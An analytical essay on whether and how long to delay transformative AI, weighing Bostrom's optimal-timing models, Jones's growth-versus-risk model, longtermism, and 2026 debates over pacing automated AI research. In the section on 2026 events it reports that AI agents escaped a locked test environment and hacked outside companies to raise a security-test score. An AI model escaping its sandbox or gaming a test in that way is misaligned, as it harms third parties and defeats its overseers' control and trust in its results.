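# Does the Long-Run Future Justify Delaying Transformative AI? How the Answer Depends on the Quality of Governance

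## What has to be decided

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its strongest form is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Several companies are trying to build it. Many of their employees expect it to cure diseases and make the world much richer, and many of them also worry that it could kill everyone or leave humans without control of the future. Delay, meaning any deliberate postponement of transformative AI, would give more time to prevent such a disaster but would also postpone the cures.

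The case for waiting starts from the fact that safety work takes time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee writes in a personal capacity that developers need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next systems they build will not destroy humanity. When AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to Fortune (2026).

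The case against waiting starts from the death rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year. If superintelligence worked as its builders hope, it could prevent many of those deaths, so during a year of waiting people would die who could have been saved, even if nothing else went wrong.

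### Why the question became practical in 2026

For a long time this was mostly an argument among academics and AI sceptics. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to three disclosures. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a security test. OpenAI paused its model training in response.

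The June disclosure matters most for timing. If AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems, each generation may follow the last much faster, leaving less time for safety work in between.

A week after OpenAI's report, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures in one early count and later more than 1,300. The signatories' only request was that Washington support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need the option to gain time. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together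 do not exist.

They asked for tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. They named no date, danger threshold or mechanism. Some of the coverage misrepresented the request as a call to slow down, including the headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Nolan (2026) described it more accurately in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

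According to a tally reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division signed the letter, including about 10% at Anthropic and 2% at Google. That is too few to show what the industry as a whole thinks. The letter's weight comes from the seniority of its signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories do not all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires coordinating to slow the race. Danny Sawyer of Google, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking.

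People with such different expectations could sign the same sentence partly because "pacing" is a vague word. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research group, made that criticism in its analysis of the letter and added that the text offers no specific justification for its claims. The AI critic Ed Zitron went further in September, saying that nobody had properly explained what a slowdown would be, in remarks quoted in The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*

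### What is delayed, for how long and by whom

"Should we delay?" runs several questions together, and the answers can differ.

One decision is what to delay. A government or company could hold back training, the process that produces more capable models. It could hold back deployment, so that companies could build new systems but not release them. Or it could restrict automated AI research, the use of AI to build better AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, favoured holding back deployment. Responding to calls for pacing, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Delaying deployment would not have prevented the July escape, which happened during an internal test. It would also mean that only the companies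 could use the strongest systems.

To restrict automated research, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies should use a model for AI research only after some months, perhaps nine, have passed since it finished training. The public would then probably have access to each model before its developer used it to speed up research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* sets out the general principle that a restriction should apply at the point in the technology where the risk arises.

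Duration also has to be decided. Under a slower pace, work continues but each step takes longer. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a "speed limit", under which a company works out how fast it can advance safely and commits not to go faster unless it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. AI Futures Project's version restricts how companies use their computing power. For example, they would have to devote 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

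A fixed pause stops the work for a set period. In Bostrom's example, the United States and China suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle. An open-ended ban lasts until someone with the authority to lift it does so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence after a very long wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a slower pace and calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

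These are less distinct than their names suggest. Bostrom warns that a moratorium presented as brief could become a permanent ban. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. Anyone who supports a two-year pause therefore has to ask how likely it is to end after two years.

Much of that depends on who imposes the delay. A single company with a lead over its rivals can use some of that lead to take extra precautions. This requires no regulator, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom notes that current leads are a few months at most. A government can hold everyone under its jurisdiction back for longer, but it might do so for too long or exempt its own military. An international agreement keeps the work from moving elsewhere, and for the same reason it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

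### Whose lives count

Two people can agree on every fact about a proposed delay and still disagree about whether it is worth it, because they differ on whose lives to count.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. If a couple decides not to have a child who would probably have been happy, this view holds that the decision makes nothing worse, apart from its effects on the couple and those around them, because nobody has missed out.

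On an impersonal view, lives that may or may not come to exist also count when we compare outcomes. Suppose a doctor advises a woman to finish a course of medicine before she conceives, because a child conceived now would probably have a painful illness. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Waiting does not benefit the child she would have had now, because that child will never exist. Most people still think she should wait. On the impersonal view, the reason is simply that the healthier life is the better one to bring about, whoever lives it.

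The two views weigh extinction from AI differently. Both count the roughly eight billion people who would die. The impersonal view also counts everyone who would have lived afterwards, possibly over millions of years. Compared with that loss, a few decades of waiting can seem minor, and Bostrom argued on this basis in 2003 that even very long delays might be justified if they lowered the risk. His 2026 paper deliberately adopts the person-affecting view and mostly arrives at short delays. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main moral consideration in choices made today, usually rests on the impersonal view. A person can also give some weight to both views, but then has to decide how much to give each.

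### What goes on each side

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible loss of most of what the future could have been. A permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify even if everyone survived its founding. So could an irreversible ban on advanced AI, if most of what humanity might achieve depends on that technology.

Delay has two main drawbacks. During the wait, some people die or suffer because they don't have the AI that would have helped them. The world also stays exposed to background risk, which is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics.

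In return, delay may lower launch risk, the probability that deploying transformative AI at a given date causes an existential catastrophe. The rate of safety progress is the proportion by which launch risk falls for each year of delay. At a rate of 10%, a launch risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Each year of delay reduces the risk by less than the year before, while deaths and background risk continue to accumulate. So even someone who favours delay will usually find a point after which waiting longer does more harm than good.

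Delay may also change value given survival, which is how good we should expect the long-run future to be if no existential catastrophe occurs at launch. Humanity could survive and still end up with a future much poorer, crueller or less free than it might have had. We should count each bad outcome only once, because counting it as both launch risk and lower value given survival would exaggerate the case for waiting. A dictatorship that permanently destroys nearly everything worth having is part of launch risk, while one that leaves the future half as good as it could have been lowers value given survival.

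*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes a narrower version of this comparison. Superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, so postponing it prolongs exposure to them. Delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. This test is sound for survival alone, but it leaves out the people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime, who matter a great deal on a person-affecting view, and how good the surviving future would be, which matters a great deal on an impersonal view.

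### Where governance quality enters

Governance quality is how competently, honestly and accountably the bodies that control AI use their power. Those bodies include states, companies and international organisations. Governance quality affects the comparison in three places.

The quality of governance affects the rate of safety progress during a delay because it affects how well people use the time. Delay alone makes no system safer. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the question for earlier pause proposals was always what anyone would do with the extra time. IFP's answer is to set risk thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to making models safer, making society more resilient or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under worse governance, people could spend the same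 year on what Bostrom calls safety theater, rules that add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real danger.

Delay affects who holds power when transformative AI arrives. IFP describes how a company that automates its research could open a widening gap between its internal models and those available to everyone else, giving it great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. IFP calls this speculative. But whoever controls the first superintelligence might shape what follows for a very long time, so delay could raise or lower value given survival, depending on whether it leaves more or less accountable people in charge.

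The quality of governance also affects the delay itself, because someone has to run it. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred scheme, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would enforce a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group thinks this would work best if done well, but concedes that such judgements give a malicious government a way to punish a company it dislikes, which a uniform rule about computing power would not. The best design may therefore depend on whether the government can be trusted.

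Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic, whose chief executive is calling for restraint, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest is a reason to want outside oversight, though it does not make the proposal wrong. In late September 2026 the US president and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary.

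Good governance in one of these places does not guarantee it in another. A state might fund excellent safety research and still be a dangerous owner of superintelligence.

### Compared with what

The first common error in this debate is to compare delay with a safe present, or a launch with a perfectly managed pause.

Bostrom rightly argues that forgoing transformative AI is also risky. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient has perhaps months to live, and the small daily risk of death adds up. With surgery, the patient may die on the table or gain many good years. Whether to wait depends on factors such as whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Critics of AI development often compare it instead to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can simply decline to play.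 Bostrom's analogy fits the person-affecting view better than the impersonal one, since a patient risks only their own life, and it assumes consent that most of humanity has not given.

A perfectly managed pause is just as unrealistic. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people conclude it was pointless and refuse the next one. Work might move into secret programmes or to less cooperative states. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends. These risks don't show that every delay is a mistake, and it would be equally wrong to compare a badly run moratorium with a smooth launch. The right comparison is between the delay that existing institutions would actually produce and the launch they would produce without it.

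That second course may also lead to delay. IFP expects that if serious harm occurs and nobody has prepared, the public will demand action and may get something crude, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers could keep going, and transformative AI might be delayed by much less than American development was. But AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

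## Counting what delay costs people alive now

Most of the roughly 170,000 people who die each day die of ageing and other medical conditions. Medicine good enough to treat ageing could prevent most deaths. Nobody knows how many of these deaths transformative AI would prevent, how soon the treatments would reach patients, or how far medicine would advance without AI. The harm that delay would do to people alive now depends on all three.

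### How many deaths a delay could cause

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then need more time to reach most of the world. Superintelligence could design better drugs, but doctors would still have to test them on patients. A treatment for ageing might need years of follow-up before anyone could be confident that it worked.

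Delay is still harmful when rollout is slow, though. Suppose treatments reach everyone 15 years after launch. A launch in 2030 brings them in 2045, and a launch in 2031 brings them in 2046. The one-year delay therefore causes a full year of preventable deaths, in 2045 instead of 2030.

Delay would harm patients less if governments used it to shorten the rollout. If regulators and health services spent a three-year delay preparing faster trials and more manufacturing, and so cut the rollout from 15 years to 12, patients would lose no time. Delay would also do less harm if it applied only to the most capable systems, because drug developers could keep using weaker AI. Governments could do both, but probably only if they were competent.

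About 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 620 million in ten years. If AI medicine could prevent half of all deaths, delaying it by ten years would lead to about 310 million deaths that it could have prevented. If it could prevent a tenth, the figure would be 62 million. Opponents of a pause sometimes say that a ten-year delay could lead to about a billion such deaths, which is too high. Deaths will become more frequent as the world's population ages, but reaching a billion would take an average of 100 million a year, compared with about 62 million now. AI would also have to prevent nearly all of them, including deaths from accidents and violence.

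With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk from launching AI means 80 million expected deaths. Even if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. So if we count only lives, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

### When a gamble lengthens the average life

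Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If it is launched, he assumes that medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, still dying of accidents and other causes but not growing frail.

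If the launch has probability x of immediately killing everyone, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better on this measure if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Most of that tolerance for risk comes from assuming a 1,400-year lifespan. Bostrom also works out the threshold if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves harder to treat than hoped. It falls to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch is twice as good as life now. The 97% figure is therefore not relevant for anyone who doubts that AI will end ageing. It also comes from comparing launching now only with never launching, and launching later might be better than either.

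### The best date to launch

To find the best date, Bostrom lets launch risk fall as safety research advances. His model needs four quantities:

- p0 is launch risk today.
- r is the speed at which launch risk falls. If it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a fall of 10% a year, r is about 0.105. After t years, launch risk is p0·e^(−rt).
- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 more years.
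- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. Waiting raises the chance that the launch goes well but lowers the chance of being there to benefit. The two effects balance at

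t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

where t* is the wait that gives the longest expected life. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

If the risk falls 10% a year, the wait that maximises life expectancy in this model is about 8 months for an initial risk of 20% and about 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50%. In both cases, the wait ends when the chance that launching kills everyone has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), or about 19%.

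The table gives Bostrom's waits for several rates of safety progress. The last column follows from his formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% | Best wait if risk starts at 80% | Risk below which waiting no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
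| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

The wait is longest when progress in reducing risk is neither very slow nor very fast. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, a year's delay lowers it only to 49.5%, while 2.5% of the population dies, so there is little reason to wait. If risk falls by 90% a year, it drops to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, which leaves little risk for further delay to remove.

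The best wait can therefore be short whether things are going well or badly. In this model, if the risk starts at 50%, a world that makes almost no safety progress should launch at once, with a 50% chance that everyone dies. A world that makes very fast progress should launch within two years, at a risk of about 1%.

### Why these waits are probably too short

A constant annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. Most people alive today will die several decades from now. With eight billion people, the constant rate implies 200 million deaths next year, while the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8%.

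This strongly affects whether the world should wait another year, because that depends on how many people will die during that year. It doesn't change the 97% threshold, which depends only on total years.

If the initial risk is 20% and falls 10% a year, using an annual death rate of 0.8% instead of 2.5% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The risk at which the wait ends drops from 19% to about 6%. Eleven years is a slight overestimate, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. With a death rate of 1%, the wait is between eight and nine years. These assumptions therefore support a delay of roughly a decade, even if only existing people count and AI would end ageing.

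With this correction, waiting beyond some point still does more harm than good, and that point still comes sooner when progress is very fast or very slow. The figures in the rest of this section keep Bostrom's 2.5%, so the direction of each change is more reliable than the length of any wait.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom's first extension is a discount rate, which gives less weight to years further in the future. A 3% rate lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years if risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to 11.3 if it starts at 50%. Discounting shrinks the potential gain from launching much more than the potential loss. At 3%, the 1,400 years of life expected if AI goes well are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years expected without it are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to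 44%.

Life might also be better after a successful launch, which would shorten the best wait. If each year after launch is worth twice as much as a year now, and the 3% discount rate still applies, it is best not to wait at all at a starting risk of 20%, and the best wait at a starting risk of 50% falls to 6.7 years. If each year is worth ten times as much, the best wait at 50% falls to 4.1 years. But waiting can still be worthwhile because it can improve people's chances of reaching that future. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%.

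People who discount the future heavily prefer to wait if the launch only lengthens life, because most of that gain is centuries away. But they want the launch sooner if it makes life much better straight away.

The next extension is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, because the next 40 years matter more to them than the 40 after that. Bostrom adds a moderate degree of this caution, based on research into how people value length of life. In the version where life becomes twice as good, this lengthens the wait from zero to 1.1 years if risk starts at 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years if it starts at 50%. In the 50% case, launch still happens when the risk is about 21%. The change is modest because the assumed caution is modest, and economists often assume much more when they study money.

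Medical progress without superintelligence could change the answer more than any of these. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, but he does not estimate its probability. The missing estimate is a serious gap because the case for hurrying assumes that people alive today have no other way to live much longer. A delay that did not restrict medical AI would make a breakthrough more likely.

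### Who gains from an early launch

An average hides how much the effect of delay varies between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that everyone would have after a successful launch in Bostrom's model, so waiting a year takes almost nothing off that person's life expectancy. But if launch risk falls 10% a year, the formula implies that someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would live longer on average if the launch happened at once, as long as the risk at launch was below about 48%.

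People who are ill, poor or miserable also have more reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that giving more weight to benefits for people who are badly off therefore shortens the best wait. Poor countries have younger populations than rich countries, but their people still have fewer years left on average because their life expectancy is shorter.

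This argument assumes that the worst off would receive the treatments. If rich countries had them 20 years before poor ones, people in poor countries would face the same risk of extinction for a smaller and later benefit. Priority to the worst off favours an early launch only if the governments and companies that control the technology would share it.

The best wait also depends on how we decide who is worst off. Counting the people with the fewest years left as worst off gives extra weight to the old and shortens the best wait, while counting those who have lived the fewest years so far gives extra weight to the young and lengthens it. Bostrom rejects the latter measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a medicine, when there is only enough to save one of them, and he sees no reason to favour the younger one.

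Bostrom also considers the view that about 70 years is a full life and that further years add little. On this view, the best wait would be considerably longer, because the young could lose decades that matter while the old would gain little. He thinks people find the idea plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even under present conditions, many old people value more time. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

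### Why longer life justifies more risk than greater wealth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines the same trade-off in terms of economic growth. In its first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year it runs, and society has to choose how long to run it. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

How long society should run the AI depends on how much people value a year of life relative to a year of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average yearly consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money. Here the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is 10, so society should keep running the AI until the ratio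 reaches 10.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In Jones's model, if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists usually assume that extra consumption loses value faster. If there is a ceiling on how much welfare consumption can provide, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not run the AI at all in either case.

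Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. Society decides once whether to adopt AI and, if it does, faces the whole risk of extinction immediately. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and average lifespan either stays at 100 years or rises to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses value faster as consumption rises.

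| Value of γ | 10% growth, 100-year lives | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite consumption, 100-year lives | Infinite consumption, 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, while doubling the length of life raises it to 29%. A person who already has plenty gains little from more wealth but much more from an extra century in which to enjoy it. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the two trade off directly.

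The prospect of great wealth therefore justifies very little risk for people who are already comfortable. The case for hurrying depends mainly on medicine. People in poor countries have more reason to accept risk for higher living standards, since extra consumption benefits them more.

Jones also counts people who will be born later, so his view is not strictly person-affecting. When he gives the future more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy more. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. Part of that rise comes from his assumption that the birth rate stays the same while deaths fall, which makes the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no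 discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Neither of Jones's models lets risk fall while society waits, so we cannot use his thresholds to decide when to launch. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is as low as it can get. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

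### What critics say the numbers leave out

Bostrom posted his paper on an internet forum, where several readers objected that existing people care about their children's happiness and humanity's survival as well as their own years of life. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a longer wait, but replied that concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one. He also agreed that many people do not want the world to end, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

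His reply about families is reasonable, but this analysis should also count the wish for humanity to continue, because existing people have that wish. Even a weak version would matter. Suppose people were willing to give up a tenth of their expected remaining years to make humanity's survival more likely. In Bostrom's model, with an initial risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

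Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. By that reasoning, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the first, since the survivors could rebuild.

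Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level of risk. He added that killing some people to benefit others may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. This is a fair defence against the charge that he endorses the deal. But his more detailed models have the same problem at lower levels of risk, since a 19% launch risk corresponds to the certain death of about 1.5 billion people.

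The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of serving the cause of acceleration. He thinks the restriction to existing people gives Bostrom deniability, because Bostrom can reach alarming conclusions and then say they follow from a view he was only exploring. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

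The first charge is partly right. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but he sums it up in the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which favours reaching the capability quickly and pausing before full deployment. That advice comes from a later model in which safety work speeds up once the system exists. When a forum reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, Bostrom called this plausible.

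The results of Bostrom's model are less extreme than Häggström suggests. He points out that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in the model at a 95% risk of doom, but this is true only when waiting brings no safety progress and distant years count as much as near ones. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, the best choice at that level of risk is never to launch.

On consent, Bostrom told another critic that someone can work out what a decision would do for people without settling who should make it. That is true, but it does not answer Häggström's complaint, because a calculation that favours launching does not give a company or a government the right to go ahead.

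One reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity might then have died out long ago. Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. He had also planned to analyse the best timing from the impersonal view, but left that analysis out to avoid making the paper even longer, and says he may never write it.

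## Deciding how much the far future counts

Bostrom had already given an influential account of the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). His argument seems to justify delays far longer than anyone has proposed, but this depends on how long civilisation would last, who would inherit it, and whether waiting would make a catastrophe less likely.

### Why *Astronomical Waste* puts safety before speed

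*Astronomical Waste* starts from the fact that stars give off energy nobody uses, which a civilisation that settled other star systems could use to support people. Bostrom considers our local supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10 trillion (10^13) stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. If each of them lived for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose about 30 trillion possible lives.

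For his larger estimate, he counts minds running on computers instead of biological people. He assumes that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that a human mind needs 10^17. The same stars could then support 10^38 minds, and each second of delay would lose about 3 × 10^28 lives.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants to produce as much well-being as possible, should not hurry, even though these figures seem to favor it. Delay loses a small part of a very long future, while an existential catastrophe destroys all or nearly all of it.

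Suppose civilisation could last a billion years after settling the stars, and every year would be equally good. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, and raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would gain the same amount. Bostrom says that a one-point increase is worth a delay of "over 10 million years" because galaxies last several billion years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

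### What the enormous number leaves undecided

The calculation gives the value of removing a percentage point of risk, but people often forget to ask whether delay would remove one. If waiting ten years left launch risk unchanged, the far future would gain nothing, and humanity would face ten more years of background risk. In that case, someone who cared only about survival should want to launch at once.

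On the impersonal view, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers launch risk enough to outweigh the background risk it adds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies a similar rule to an AI lab deciding whether to pause for a month. Bostrom cites Binder's (2021) simple model of the same trade-off.

If b is background risk per year and launch risk starts at p0 and falls at rate r, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

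e^(−bt) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

This chance is highest when launch risk p has fallen far enough that p/(1 − p) = b/r. If launch risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, and background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 29 years, by which time launch risk is just under 1%. With a background risk of 0.01% a year, the best wait is 51 years.

The size of the future cancels out of the formula because a failed launch and a pandemic during the wait would destroy the same future. The best wait is a few decades instead of millions of years because by then there is hardly any launch risk left to remove. For the same launch risk and rate of safety progress, the corrected calculation for people alive today gave a wait of about 11 years. The two views disagree by much less than the figure of ten million years suggests.

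The size of the future matters when we weigh humanity's survival against other concerns, above all the deaths of people who would miss the benefits of AI medicine.

### The case for strong longtermism

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) extends Bostrom's argument to other choices. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which can mean any time more than a century from now.

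Greaves and MacAskill's first premise is that the expected number of future lives is vast. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 10^14 more lives. If biological humans settle the Milky Way, there could be 10^36. The largest possibilities dominate the expected number, because even a 0.01% chance of settling the galaxy adds 10^32 lives, while a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, they conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24.

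Their second premise is that we can predictably improve that future. Extinction is permanent and survival tends to continue, so a small change in the chance of extinction this century has long-lasting effects. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. If the future holds 10^24 expected lives, every $100 spent this way saves about 200 million of them. Malaria nets, among the best ways to help people now, save about 0.025 lives per $100.

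If the estimate were 10^14 expected lives instead of 10^24, the health spending would save about 0.02 lives per $100, slightly fewer than malaria nets save. The argument therefore depends on there being some chance of a future with many more lives than a few thousand more centuries on Earth would contain.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that we have a duty to act on these benefits when doing so requires little sacrifice from us and breaks no serious moral rule. Donating to pandemic prevention may meet those conditions. A long delay to AI might not, because some people would die as a result, and most of them would have had no say in the decision. So a person could agree that the far future matters most and still deny that governments may impose a delay whenever it would help the far future.

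*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) notes that the standard case for longtermism concerns only a small set of risks and choices. The timing of superintelligence is probably one of those choices, if any is.

### A vast future requires lasting safety

A future of 10^24 lives is possible only if humanity survives this century and then keeps surviving. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what happens if it stays in danger. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century has value v. The expected value of the future is then

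v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 10% per century, humanity would last another nine centuries on average. Lowering launch risk by one percentage point would then add 1% of that, or about nine years of civilisation, compared with ten million years if humanity would otherwise last another billion on average. For humanity to last that long, the risk would have to be about one in ten million per century.

The more dangerous we think the future is, the less we gain by removing a percentage point of risk now, because humanity would probably soon die of something else. In Thorstad's model, removing a point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk per century is 0.2% as when it is 20%. In a blog post, Thorstad observes that people who give alarming estimates of existential risk to show how much it matters may be weakening their own case. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad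 (2024) argues that correcting three common mistakes lowers the value of reducing the risk well below leading estimates.

Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one adds less to the value of reducing risk than we might expect. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times that value.

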